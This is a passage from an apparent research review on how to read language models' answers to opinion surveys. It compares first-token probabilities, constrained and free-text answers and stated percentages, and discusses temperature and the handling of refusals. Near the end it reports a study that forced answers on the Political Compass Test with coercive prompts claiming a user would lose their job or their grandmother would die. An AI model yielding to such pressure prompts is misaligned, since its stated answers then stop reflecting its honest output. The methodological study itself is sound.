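Written answers were more accurate than first-token answers for all six models, and the two models with the highest mismatch rates had by far the largest gaps in accuracy. For Gemma 7B, *Look at the Text* reports 50.8% accuracy from the text and 30.2% from the first token, which is not far above guessing. The same paper reports 43.1% from the text for Llama 2 7B instead of 41.0%, so reading written answers also involves some error or choice.

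The total scores show little of the disagreement. Llama 2 7B's first-token and written answers differed on 51.4% of the questions, but its two accuracy scores are only 6.1 points apart. The whole gap comes from the questions where the answers differed, on which the written answer was right more often, but sometimes the first token was right, and often neither was. Two opinion scores could also be close even if half of the underlying answers conflict.

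In one MMLU subject, the model judges whether short scenarios are morally wrong. Llama 2 7B refused all 895 of these questions in its written answers, so its text accuracy was zero. First-token scoring still produced letters, some of which were marked correct. *Look at the Text* treated equal accuracy across the option letters as a sign of no bias, so the model's written answers, with zero accuracy for every letter, also received a perfect bias score.

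The follow-up then altered the questions by adding typing errors, swapping words or reordering the options. With reordered options, Gemma's entropy was 0.87 for the first token and 0.56 for the text. For Mistral 7B, it was 0.52 for both. When the researchers added "No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I don't know" to the list, the Llama and Gemma models' first-token answers changed on up to nearly 70% of the questions, far more often than their text answers. Mistral 7B's answers changed on about a quarter of the questions with either method.

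They also tried PriDe, a correction that estimates a model's preference for particular letters and removes it from the probabilities. For Gemma and Llama 2 7B, the written answers still showed less bias than the corrected probabilities. For Mistral 7B, which usually began its reply with the letter of its answer, the correction helped and the written answers had no advantage.

*Beyond Probabilities* (Lyu, Wu and Aji, 2024) also compared the two measures, using ten models and three exam collections, and found quite different rates of disagreement from Wang and colleagues for some of the same models. For Llama 2 7B Chat on MMLU, the letter with the highest probability differed from the written answer on 18.6% of questions, compared with 51.4% in Wang and colleagues' study. For Mistral 7B Instruct, 60.8% of the answers differed, compared with 10% or 15% in the earlier study.

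Differences in prompts are a likely reason for the disagreement. To measure first-token probabilities, Lyu and colleagues ended the prompt with "The correct answer is", which makes a letter a natural continuation for some models, but they let the models write freely in the comparison condition. Wang and colleagues asked for a letter in both conditions. A mismatch rate therefore depends on the prompts as well as the model, so researchers cannot apply one study's rate to another.

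Lyu and colleagues also found that token probabilities and written answers usually agreed more in conversationally tuned models than in the corresponding base models. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, agreement rose from 26.4% in the base version of Llama 2 7B to 82.9% in the chat version. Base models often fail to write a clear answer, so tuning can remove one source of disagreement while adding others, such as opening phrases and refusals. *My Answer is C* tested no base models, so it could not make this comparison.

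Scoring the full wording of each option instead of its letter did not generally improve agreement with the model's written answers. When Lyu and colleagues tried this with the same chat model on TruthfulQA, agreement fell to 26.4%. Adding worked examples to the prompt also reduced agreement with the model's ordinary written answers, which fits the copying that Wang and colleagues observed.

### Newer models and written reasoning

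Work from 2025 and 2026 gives reason to doubt that the problem has disappeared, even though the models in these comparisons are now several generations old and mismatches fell from 66.2% to 13.3% as model size increased. Most of that work studies the problem in other ways, rather than by counting mismatches on opinion polls again.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, found an extreme case in Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models. They quoted an exam question in the prompt, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. They then asked the model how many out of 100 readers who had seen only a short note would answer correctly, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the options. In one example the model first answered the exam question, writing "A", and then gave its forecast, "50", on the next line.

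First-token scoring read the forecast from the position of the "A". On 120 such prompts, Qwen3-4B ranked an exam letter first 118 times, and the median total probability on the five numbers was about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵. Rescaling these tiny values still produced an ordinary-looking forecast. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, the forecasts separated correct from incorrect readers no better than chance (0.49, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Starting the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the figure to 0.62. When the researchers deleted the exam question's own instruction, the models stopped opening with an exam letter.

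This was a forecasting task, but survey prompts can have the same structure. A prompt that quotes an earlier questionnaire item and then asks how a certain group would answer also contains two questions the model could answer. Guo and colleagues recommend checking the total probability on the permitted answers, as Santurkar and colleagues did, and treat a median total below one half as a warning.

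Many models have separate tokens for "C" and for "C" with a space in front, and *Mind the Gap* (2025) shows that choosing one over the other changed exam accuracy by up to 11 percentage points. Santurkar et al. and Wang et al. both used the letter without the space, but the exam results favour including it.

When a model reasons before it answers, the first token belongs to the reasoning, and its probability may be almost unrelated to the conclusion. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) illustrates this with school mathematics problems. The tuned version of Gemma 4 31B gave a single first token a probability of 0.995, but it solved almost the same share of the problems when the researchers forced it to start with any of the 20 most probable first tokens.

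A researcher can let the model finish its reasoning and then read the probabilities at the next position. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, did this with two Qwen 3 models when simulating respondents to American and German political surveys. Methods based on token probabilities still produced more invalid answers than the alternatives, especially with reasoning models. Placing "My answer is" before the answer position did not help consistently. Across all the models, it significantly improved predictions of individual answers on one of four surveys and slightly worsened them on another.

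The resulting probability also has a different meaning. It applies to one particular chain of reasoning r, whereas the share for the question as a whole is an average over all the chains the model might write:

P(a) = Σ P(r) P(a | r)

Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of a model's reasoning chains end by favouring A and 40% by favouring B, and that the model then assigns a probability of 0.99 to whichever option it has just argued for. A single run gives either 99/1 or 1/99, while the true split is about 60/40. To estimate that split, the researcher has to generate many chains, and collecting the written answers as well takes little extra computation. First-token scoring therefore loses the advantage of needing only one request.

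Reasoning makes the final answer easier to locate in some respects. In *Mind the Gap*, changing how the space before the answer letter was tokenized changed Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 2.5 points when the model answered without reasoning. When it reasoned step by step before answering, the difference fell to 0.5 points and was no longer statistically significant.

### What a mismatch proves

First-token probabilities correctly describe how the model's replies begin. The ratio between the answer letters' probabilities reflects how the model's answers divide only if the replies that begin some other way divide in the same proportions. Wang and colleagues show that in several tuned models they do not.

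For a researcher who wants to know what users will read, the written answer is therefore the right thing to measure. A first-token score can substitute for it only if someone has checked that the two agree. The exam results support using the text, as does its greater stability in most models.

A written answer does not necessarily reveal a model's opinion better than first-token probabilities do. One model, asked whether hunting was a major reason, a minor reason or no reason why it owned a gun, wrote that the "correct answer" was a major reason, because the question listed hunting as a valid one. First-token scoring might have given another letter, but neither answer would have been evidence of the model's views on guns. Text from greedy decoding also doesn't show how much the model's answers would vary if they were sampled.

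The case for using probabilities is strongest when the aim is to find out what a model has learned, as in Hu and Levy's tests of English. Guo and colleagues found that even the probabilities of very unlikely tokens can be informative. They asked Qwen3 models whether their own answers to test questions were true. "True" and "False" had a median combined probability of at most about one in ten million, because the models were about to write a letter instead. The ratio of the two probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, scoring 0.66 on exam questions and 0.86 on trivia on the same scale, where chance is 0.5.

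A low total probability on the answer options is therefore a reason to distrust a score, but it doesn't prove that the score contains no information. Guo and colleagues could tell the useful ratio from the useless forecast only because they knew the correct answers. When a model simulates a group's opinion, human survey data can serve as the correct answers. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compares base and tuned models as simulators of public opinion. It favors sampled written answers but reports that first-token results supported its main conclusions. No comparable data exist for the model's own supposed opinion, so a first-token score that conflicts with the written answer has little else to support it.

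## Turning generated text into a survey answer

A researcher who measures what a model writes still has to match each reply to the survey's options. She can ask for a short answer, use software to block any output that isn't an option, let the model reason before it chooses, have a second model classify free-text replies, or ask for percentages. She also has to decide how many replies to collect and at what temperature, both of which affect how divided the model appears.

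### Five ways to get from text to an option

The simplest method is to list the options in the prompt and tell the model to reply with one letter. A short program called a parser then searches the reply for that letter. This fails when the reply contains no option letter or several, or when the parser misreads it, as Wang and colleagues' first parser often did.

Researchers often drop replies that a parser cannot read, and this can distort the share of each answer. Suppose a model answers "A lot" in 60 replies out of 100 and "A little" in 40, but half of the "A lot" replies are full sentences that the parser cannot read. That leaves 30 "A lot" replies and 40 "A little" replies, so the share of "A lot" falls from 60% to 43%. Researchers should therefore report how many replies they discarded.

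Constrained generation removes the parsing problem. Before choosing each token, the program sets the probability of every token that would break the required format to zero and rescales the rest. In the version that Ahnert and colleagues call restricted choice, the model replies in JSON, a machine-readable format, and the software permits only the survey's options in the field "answer_option". Every reply is then valid, even when the model would otherwise have declined to answer.

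The rescaling can also change which option is most likely. Suppose that a model, without constraints, would begin half of its replies with "A", but mostly to write something like "A difficult question". It would write "A lot" in 3% of replies, "A little" in 2% and "Nothing at all" in 10%, so "Nothing at all" would make up two thirds of the valid answers. But the software first compares 0.5 for "A" with 0.1 for "Nothing", so it begins with "A" 83% of the time. It then permits only "lot" or "little" after "A", which leaves "Nothing at all" with 17%. The distortion is smaller if the model would probably have followed the format anyway, so it helps to describe the format in the prompt as well as enforce it.

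A researcher can also put a field for reasoning before the answer field. The model then writes an argument of any length, and the software restricts only the choice at the end. The researcher can inspect the argument, but the choice depends on which argument the model happened to write. The software also forces a choice when the argument reaches no conclusion.

When the models in *Emulate or Estimate?* answered in free text, they did not see the options. They replied to 59 of Pew's questions about the economy as if in an interview, and another model, the judge, assigned each reply to an option or marked it unusable. Between 13% and 21% of the base models' replies were unusable. In a check of 200 replies, the judge agreed with a member of the research team on 74%. They agreed on 81% of the 146 replies that both assigned to an option.

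Collecting more replies does not correct a judge's errors. If a model's replies divide 80/20 between two options and the judge assigns a tenth of each kind to the wrong option, the result is 74/26 however many replies it reads. A judge may also label the same text differently when run again. In one of the labelling tasks in *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025), Mistral Large's consistency across repeated runs was imperfect even at temperature 0 (0.911) and fell to 0.611 at temperature 1.5.

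Ahnert and colleagues had each model classify its own free text. The classification format listed only the survey's options, so the model apparently assigned one of them even to a text that took no side.

The remaining method is to ask the model for a verbalised distribution, in which a single reply gives a percentage for each option, such as 55% for "A lot", 30% for "A little" and 15% for "Nothing at all". Missing options and percentages that do not add up to 100 are easy to spot. It is harder to tell what the percentages describe, because the model writes them like any other text and might not choose "A lot" in 55 runs out of 100.

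### What repetition adds

If a researcher asks the same question in n separate conversations and a share p of the replies chooses an option, the standard error of that share is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is the typical distance between an option's share of the sampled replies and its share of an unlimited number of replies. With 100 replies and a share of 60%, it is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049, or 4.9 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%. Halving the error takes four times as many replies. An option that the model chooses 1% of the time has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 replies.

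Some studies use far fewer replies. One method in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) builds a distribution from five replies at temperature 0.7. Every share is then a multiple of 20%, and the standard error for a share of 60% is 22 percentage points. A poor match with human answers may therefore come from the small sample rather than the model.

The formula assumes that the replies are independent. *Artificial Finance* (2025) ran each of its 100 trials per model in a new session, so that no reply could influence the next. When a model writes many answers in one reply, each answer depends on the ones before it, so the formula does not apply.

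The standard error also measures only the randomness of the draws. *Artificial Finance* reports no variation in the models' answers to several of its 14 questions about money. When all the sampled answers to a question are the same, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even if rewording the question would change the answer.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly under greedy decoding adds almost no information. A model that would choose A in 51% of sampled replies and B in 49% can choose A every time when decoded greedily. A model with a 99/1 split would do the same, so a researcher who sees only greedy answers cannot tell the two models apart.

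Greedy decoding can produce the less common answer, because it picks the most probable token at each step rather than the most probable answer. Suppose 40% of sampled replies begin with "Well" and choose A, and the other 60% choose B, half beginning with "Honestly" and half with "Overall". Greedy decoding starts with "Well" and answers A, although most sampled replies choose B.

### How temperature changes the spread

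Sampling shows some of the variation that greedy decoding hides, but the amount depends on the temperature. Temperature also changes the average answer. In the earlier example, a model put 44%, 33%, 15% and 8% on four options at temperature 1. If the options are points 1 to 4 on a scale, the average answer is 1.05 at temperature 0.1, 1.87 at 1 and 2.43 at 10. Raising the temperature can therefore make a model look more moderate as well as more divided.

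*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) also reports that temperature changes the expected answer. Lowering it worsened the match with human answers for every prompting method in the study. This finding is useful for simulating people, but it does not show which temperature is right for describing the model. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so it is the natural reference point. The product's own setting is a better choice for finding out what users read.

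*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) describes a trade-off in setting the temperature. Low temperatures collapse several survey items onto one answer, while high temperatures produce more invalid replies. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), most models wrote incoherent text at a temperature of 2.0. At 1.5, the open models' replies were readable, but the researchers had to skip more than 70% of them because they broke the required format. A distribution based on the remaining replies would describe only the cases in which the model followed the format.

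Raising the temperature may also have little effect on a very confident model. If a model gives one of two options a probability of 99.9% at temperature 1, it still chooses that option in 99% of runs at 1.5. *Expressing Social Emotions* reports that raising the temperature changed the effective number of answer categories by less than 0.5 for most models. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, even at a temperature of 1.5, the tuned models' replies to the same question were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as the base models' replies, measured by shared pairs of adjacent words.

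Temperature matters less in some simulations of whole populations. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) found that the averages and standard deviations of its simulated samples hardly changed across three temperatures, although individual respondents' answers changed more. This is probably because each prompt described a different person, so most of the spread came from the descriptions. When a researcher repeats one prompt without a persona, random sampling is the only source of variation, so temperature affects the result much more.

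### Eight methods and 32 million simulated answers

Ahnert and colleagues tested how much the choice of method changes the results. They simulated 32 million responses with eight methods and ten open-weight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families. The models had between 1 and 70 billion parameters. Two Qwen models count twice toward the ten, once with reasoning and once without.

The simulations covered four political surveys. In three of them, the models predicted the votes of 4,270 respondents in the American election of 2016, 1,976 in the German election of 2017 and 6,771 in the German election of 2025. The fourth used seven Pew questions from 2021 about social and cultural change and a random sample of 500 respondents. Each prompt described one real respondent's sex, party, political views and other attributes. The models answered with greedy decoding and at their default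 temperatures.

The researchers also tested every method on four versions of the answer scale. The options were either written out or labelled with letters, and were listed in either the original or reversed order. A good method should give the same answer in all four versions. The researchers measured this with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when answers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If chance would give 50% agreement and the actual agreement is 87%, kappa is (0.87 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.74.

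| Method | What the researcher records | Kappa, models of 32 to 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | Probabilities of the options at the first position | 0.27 |
| First-token restricted | The same, with all other tokens blocked | 0.53 |
| Answer prefix | Probabilities of the options after "My answer is" | 0.32 |
| Restricted choice | One option in a fixed format | 0.74 |
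| Restricted reasoning | Reasoning, then one option in a fixed format | 0.69 |
| Verbalised distribution | A percentage for every option | 0.60 |
| Open-ended classification | Free text, then the option assigned to it | 0.76 |
| Open-ended distribution | Free text, then percentages based on it | 0.69 |

First-token probabilities changed most when the options were presented differently, and blocking other tokens only partly reduced this effect. Restricted choice and classified free text did about equally well, but free text took orders of magnitude more computing time. Small models were unreliable with every method. For those with 1 to 3 billion parameters, restricted choice reached only 0.18 and classified free text 0.20.

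Perfect agreement is not always desirable in a simulation. One respondent in the American survey was a strong Democrat from California who voted for Trump. A method that always predicts a Clinton vote from this description is consistent, but it leaves such people out of the simulated electorate.

Restricted choice was also the best method for predicting individual votes. Its F1 score, averaged over the options (1 is perfect), was higher than that of first-token probabilities by 0.15 in the American election and by 0.24 and 0.22 in the two German ones. On the Pew questions, the gain was only 0.015 and not statistically significant.

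Verbalised distributions best matched the real answers within groups, such as women or the residents of one state, across the four surveys combined. Compared with first-token probabilities, they reduced the total variation distance from the real answers by 0.22 and 0.30 in the German elections. In the American election the reduction was 0.03 and not significant, and no other method clearly beat first-token probabilities. When Kreutner and colleagues analysed the experiment using restricted choice as the baseline, they found that verbalised distributions were significantly closer to the real answers on three of the four surveys.

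Reasoning did not consistently improve predictions. On the Pew questions, restricted reasoning predicted individual answers better than any other method, and both Qwen models did better with their built-in reasoning switched on. In all three elections, restricted choice predicted votes slightly better than restricted reasoning, and the larger Qwen model did worse with its built-in reasoning switched on. Ahnert and colleagues tested only the reasoning these models produce by default, so a more structured kind might help.

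Ahnert and colleagues told each model that it was a political scientist predicting the responses of a person described in the prompt, and they judged methods by how close the results came to human data. The study therefore does not settle how to measure a model's own answers, and they say their results may not carry over to research on the models themselves. Restricted choice, for example, prevents refusals, which is convenient when simulating an electorate but hides refusals that users would see. The agreement figures are more useful outside simulation, because a score that changes when the options are reordered is a problem for any purpose.

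### Stated percentages as opinions or estimates

Meister and colleagues tested token probabilities and stated percentages, which were more accurate. They also had the model write a sequence of 30 answers in one reply, as if it were sampling 30 members of the group. The errors below are the average total variation distance from the real answers. Giving every option an equal share would produce an error of 0.363.

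| Model | Stated percentages | Sequence of 30 answers | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | 44% |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 21% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 35% |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | 21% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 9% |

Meister and colleagues call this difference the knowledge-to-simulation gap, because the models could describe a distribution better than they could produce answers that followed it. Part of the gap may come from the short sequences, since even 30 random draws from the real human distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average.

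Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, the tuned version of Olmo 3.1 32B had an error of 0.185 when it generated percentages and 0.427 when the researchers combined 100 separate replies. Claude Opus 4.6, tested only on percentages, had an error of 0.142. *BehaviorBench* (2026) also found generated percentages more accurate for most general-purpose models, but not for models trained on data about human behaviour. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second when the researchers combined its individual answers and last when it generated percentages.

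One reason for the gap is that models are bad at choosing at random. When *Emulate or Estimate?* specified no group, it asked the tuned models for responses that "reflect the full range of American opinion", but each call returned a single answer. A model had no access to its answers from the other 99 calls, so it could follow this instruction only by choosing each answer with the right probability. *Sample What You Say* (2026) put the probabilities in the prompt and drew 250 answers per question. On questions from international surveys, the median error was still 0.10 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for the much smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B, and special training reduced the error to 0.03.

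Stated percentages can also suggest far more variety than the model's answers contain. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), a model gave probabilities for 34 or 35 travel destinations in a single reply. When asked repeatedly for one destination, it almost always gave the same answer. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 reduced the divergence between the stated and sampled distributions only from 0.64 to 0.61.

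A model can give accurate percentages for a group's opinions without expressing an opinion of its own, just as a person can say that 40% of her country supports a policy without saying whether she supports it. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) nevertheless uses verbalised distributions to represent models' opinions, because they did best in Meister and colleagues' comparison. That comparison measured how well models estimate what groups of people think, so it is not evidence that the percentages express a model's own view.

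The wording of the prompts also suggests that the model's answer is an estimate of how people would respond. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) told models to state a distribution "based on your understanding of how humans may respond". For answers without a persona, they left out the name of the group but still asked the model how people would respond.

When Liu and colleagues gave models a persona, the answer with the highest stated percentage differed from the most likely option letter on 37% of World Values Survey questions, averaged over three models. Both prompts asked about the same group, so the two results are inconsistent. Without a persona, they differed on 32% to 44% of questions, depending on the model. That isn't necessarily a contradiction, because a model's own answer can differ from the one it expects people to give. They used the probabilities of the letters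 and did not collect written replies, which might have differed from both.

The stated percentages matched the human data better than the token probabilities did, mainly because they were more spread out. With personas, the stated percentages had alignment scores of 0.84 to 0.88, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for the token probabilities. On a scale from 0 (all answers on one option) to 1 (answers evenly divided), the human answers averaged 0.77, the stated percentages 0.83 to 0.87 and the token probabilities 0.17 to 0.51. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most likely answers with the most common human ones, neither method was clearly better.

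This can produce odd rankings. When OLMo 3.1 32B was given no persona, its stated percentages ranked Mongolia second among 66 countries and regions, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolian respondents were almost evenly divided over the options, so any flat distribution would match them well. Liu and colleagues propose mixing the two distributions so that the most likely option letter usually stays first, which moved Mongolia down to tenth. However, the mixed percentages measure neither the model's estimate nor how often it would give each answer.

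Stated percentages have limits even as estimates. On the American opinion and book questions, Meister and colleagues also asked people to guess how others had answered. The guessers' average error was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4, but the researchers do not find this reassuring because nobody would base a social survey on participants' guesses about other people. The models also exaggerated differences between groups. When they answered as Democrats, they assigned an average of 13% to "very unlikely" to read a book, compared with 33% among real Democrats.

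A researcher who wants percentages to describe the model itself would have to ask the model to predict how its own answers would divide, then check that prediction against a large sample of its independent replies.

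## Refusals, hedges and forced choices

Researchers need a rule for handling replies that do not take a side, whichever method they use to read a model's answers. When such replies are common, the choice of rule can change the result by tens of percentage points. Many researchers have avoided the problem by telling the model it must pick an option, but a forced answer can differ from what the model would otherwise have written.

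### What counts as a refusal

In the replies that Wang and colleagues labelled by hand, models declined to answer in different ways. One model, asked how much confidence it had in the French president, Emmanuel Macron, chose the listed option "Refused" and explained that this was to maintain impartiality. In the earlier example about the European Union, the model declined in prose and named no option. A program that searches for option letters would record the first refusal and miss the second.

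A neutral answer differs from a refusal. "No difference", for example, is a complete answer from a person who thinks that men and women in high office make equally good role models. A hedge is harder to classify because it discusses the question but takes no clear side, often on the grounds that the answer depends on the circumstances.

A model can also choose an option and then disclaim it. For *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compiled GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey, and put them to an Anthropic model. Asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, the model chose option D, "Depends on the situation", and then wrote that as an AI system it does not make moral judgments or have personal beliefs on such issues.

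A parser would record this reply as D. A human reader could call it a hedge because of the option selected, or a refusal because of the sentence that follows. Durmus and colleagues describe the output as declining to make a moral judgement, but the disclaimer doesn't affect their scores, which come from the option probabilities (67.3% on "Depends on the situation").

Researchers can also disagree about which output is unreadable. Wang and colleagues asked whether being an evangelical Christian helps people get ahead in America, and one model answered that the effect could be positive, negative or neutral, depending on many factors. They classed this as nonsense, though another researcher might well call it a hedge. A similar reply about men and women in high office opened with "I don't have personal opinions", and they labelled it a refusal.

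Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, examined 100 replies in which models responded to a political statement without choosing one of the listed answers. In 95, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion. But 63 replies went on to argue for both sides, 22 argued for one side, and only 6 refused to answer. The refusal rate in this sample is therefore 95% if every disclaimer counts as a refusal and 6% if only a flat refusal does.

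Two of the researchers classified these replies independently. They always agreed on whether a reply contained a disclaimer that the model has no opinions, but disagreed in 18 cases about how to classify the rest of the reply. In 10 of those cases, only one of them called the reply a refusal, and the final count included fewer than 10 refusals.

A "neutral" label can also result from contradictory answers. In *CIVICS*, Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues (2024) tested base models on statements about subjects such as immigration and disability rights. They used six prompts per statement, three asking whether it was right and three asking whether it was wrong, and took a majority vote. If there was no majority, they recorded "neutral", which was the most common rating. A model that answered "Yes" to all six prompts would be rated neutral under this rule, even though its answers contradict each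 other.

### How the method affects the refusal rate

Santurkar and colleagues found that tuned models rarely refused OpinionQA questions, with rates as low as 1–2%. On some of the same questions, Wang and colleagues found a refusal rate of 51.4% for Llama 2 7B Chat. Santurkar and colleagues counted only the listed "Refused" option, measuring its share of the probability on all the options. Wang and colleagues read the written replies and counted listed refusals and refusals in prose together.

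The OpinionQA formula can give a much lower refusal rate than a person would count by reading the replies. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model begins 90% of its replies with "I" and then declines to answer. It answers A in 6% of replies, B in 3.8% and "Refused" in 0.2%. The formula divides the 0.2% for "Refused" by the 10% for all listed options, which gives a refusal rate of 2%, while a person reading the replies would count 90.2%.

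The two studies tested different models, so the gap between them is not due to method alone. Wang and colleagues found refusals most pronounced in openly available models trained not to express opinions on sensitive issues. Even within the Llama 2 family, the refusal rate fell to less than 10% for the largest model. Method still matters, because refusals caused much of the mismatch between first-token and written answers from the same models. But these results don't show how often OpenAI's older models would have refused in writing.

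The refusal rate also depends on the instructions and the temperature. Five of the six models refused most often under the loosest instruction, which was only to select a listed option. Stricter instructions and higher temperatures generally produced fewer refusals. A study should therefore report a refusal rate together with the model, prompt and settings that produced it.

These rates are also old. More recently, *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 225 scenarios. Each scenario describes a situation and two legitimate courses of action, and the model has to choose one. Of 148,500 responses in English, 2,658 (1.79%) contained no usable choice. Only 51 of those were explicit refusals, and most of the others were blank or unreadable.

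This does not show that newer models have become willing to share their opinions, because the prompt asked them to choose between two courses of action, not to give a view on abortion or the president, and it offered no way to abstain. GYROval takes its format from an earlier benchmark, CDEval. The CDEval study also looked at a few of GPT-4's free-text answers, and according to Didenko and colleagues, five out of six were balanced and favoured neither option. A model can thus choose an option nearly every time the format requires it and still take no side when it writes freely.

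### Seven treatments of the same replies

Suppose a model answers a question 100 times. It agrees in 30 replies, disagrees in 20 and refuses in 50. The researcher can report any of the following:

| Treatment of the 50 refusals | Result |
|---|---|
| Drop them | 60% agree |
| Count them as a category | 30% agree, 20% disagree, 50% refuse |
| Fill them in, in proportion to the other answers | 60% agree |
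| Fill them in with the most common answer | 80% agree |
| Place them at the midpoint, with disagree as 0 and agree as 1 | Average of 0.55 |
| Drop the whole question | No result |
| Force a choice | 30% to 80% agree, if the other 50 answers stay the same |

The lowest possible share of agreement assumes that every refusal hides a "disagree", and the highest assumes that every refusal hides an "agree". With a agreements and r refusals among n replies, the bounds are

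a/n ≤ share of agreement ≤ (a + r)/n

Here the bounds are 30% and 80%. The distance between them is the refusal rate, r/n. At a refusal rate of 2%, almost any treatment of refusals gives a similar share. At 51.4%, the bounds are 51.4 percentage points apart, so the treatment may affect the share more than the model's answers do.

If refusals are dropped, a model that agreed 3 times, disagreed twice and refused 95 times gets the same 60% agreement as a model that agreed 60 times, disagreed 40 times and never refused. Dropping refusals amounts to assuming that they would have split the same way as the answers, which the data cannot confirm.

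Dropping a whole question changes what the overall score measures. If a model refuses to discuss abortion and immigration but answers questions about libraries and recycling, its score describes only its views on libraries and recycling. Models are also harder to compare if they refused different questions. A researcher can restrict the comparison to questions that all the models answered, but these are likely to be the least controversial ones.

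Counting refusals as a separate category keeps the most information, but OpinionQA's distance measure cannot include that category, because it relies on the order of the options and a refusal has no place in that order. Durmus and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ignores order and so can treat "Don't know", an option in several of their questions, like any other answer.

Santurkar and colleagues put options such as "Neither" at the midpoint of the scale, which is reasonable for a neutral answer. With "Support" at 1 and "Oppose" at 2, "Neither" goes at 1.5. If 70% of the public supports a policy and 30% opposes it, a model that always answers "Neither" is at a distance of 0.5, compared with 0.3 for one that always supports it and 0.7 for one that always opposes it. But if the public is evenly divided, all three models are at a distance of 0.5, so the measure cannot distinguish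 a model that never takes a side from one that always takes the same side. Putting refusals written in prose at the midpoint would also count "I have no opinion" as a moderate opinion.

Didenko and colleagues excluded refusals and unreadable replies from their main analysis, then repeated it with the most common answer filled in to test whether the exclusion made a difference. Their main result is Kendall's W, which measures how well several rankings agree and is 1 if the models keep the same order in every condition. Filling in the answers changed W by at most 0.0051.

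This is reassuring for GYROval but is weak evidence about surveys with many refusals. Fewer than 2% of the responses were missing, and a ranking of models can stay the same even if their scores change. The test also filled in only 1,518 of the 2,658 missing responses. The other 1,140 apparently come from the 38 cases the paper reports in which a model gave no usable answer to a scenario in any of its 30 attempts (38 × 30 = 1,140), so there was no most common answer to fill in. Imputation therefore could not help with the scenarios that a model never answered, where a researcher knows least about what the model would have chosen.

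### Refusals as results

Pistilli and colleagues analyse refusals along with answers. Their dataset contains 699 statements on five topics, in five languages and from nine national contexts, taken from governments, parties, news agencies and civil rights groups. The researchers asked five chat models to say whether each statement was true and then explain their answer. They asked about each non-English statement twice, once in the original language and once in English translation. Command-R, one of the five models, then rated every reply from strong disagreement to strong agreement or marked it as a refusal.

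In total, 351 replies were classified as refusals, 257 of them from Alibaba's Qwen model. Each of the five models received about 1,260 prompts, so Qwen refused roughly 20% of the time, while Command-R refused eight times, or less than 1%. Command-R may really have refused that rarely, or it may have missed some refusals when judging its own replies.

Pistilli and colleagues conclude from the number of refusals that LGBTQI rights and immigration are more sensitive than the other topics. However, the dataset does not contain equally many statements on each topic. Dividing the refusals by the number of replies gives a different picture:

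| Topic | Refusals | Share of all replies on the topic |
|---|---|---|
| LGBTQI rights | 110 | 5.9% |
| Social welfare | 99 | 5.2% |
| Immigration | 75 | 6.1% |
| Disability rights | 64 | 5.8% |
| Surrogacy | 3 | 1.5% |

Refusals hardly vary by topic, except for surrogacy, which has only 33 statements. Language made a larger difference. Statements from Germany led to 77 refusals in English translation and 29 in German, and those from Italy led to 52 in English and 23 in Italian. These comparisons are more informative because the models and the content were the same. Dropping the refusals would have hidden this result and left the English and German scores based on different sets of statements.

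The stated reasons for refusing also differed between models. Qwen's refusals often mentioned access to real-time information, while those of Meta's Llama 3 often mentioned responses that perpetuate something harmful. Two of Command-R's replies called the statement subjective. A single refusal category combines all of these, so it hides the difference between citing a lack of information and objecting to the statement. Asking whether a political demand was "true" may have encouraged such replies.

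### Forcing an answer on the Political Compass Test

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire with 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents can strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no neutral option. Based on their answers, the website places respondents on two scales, from left to right on economic questions and from libertarian to authoritarian on social ones.

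Röttger and colleagues found 12 earlier studies that had given this test to language models. Ten of them used prompts meant to make the model choose one of the four answers every time. In one study, the researchers described this as giving the model "the freedom to manifest its inherent biases". The other two studies accepted freer replies but used a classifier to sort them into "agree" or "disagree", so they had no category for neutrality either. Eight of the 12 studies did not report settings such as the temperature, and only three tested whether the results held when the prompt changed.

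Röttger and colleagues then gave the test to ten models from 2023, at a temperature of zero. They first listed the four answers without telling the models that they had to choose one. They then added four increasingly forceful instructions. The mildest was to answer only with the label. In the second, they added that the model had to pick one of the four options. In the third, they told the model that the user would otherwise lose their job, and in the fourth, that the user's grandmother would die as well. A reply was valid if it chose exactly one of the four answers.

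| Model | Valid answers without forcing | Effect of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, two versions | 0% | Few or no valid answers with any instruction |
| GPT-3.5, two versions | 0% and 1.6% | At least 80.6% valid |
| Zephyr 7B | 0% | Mildest instruction worked best |
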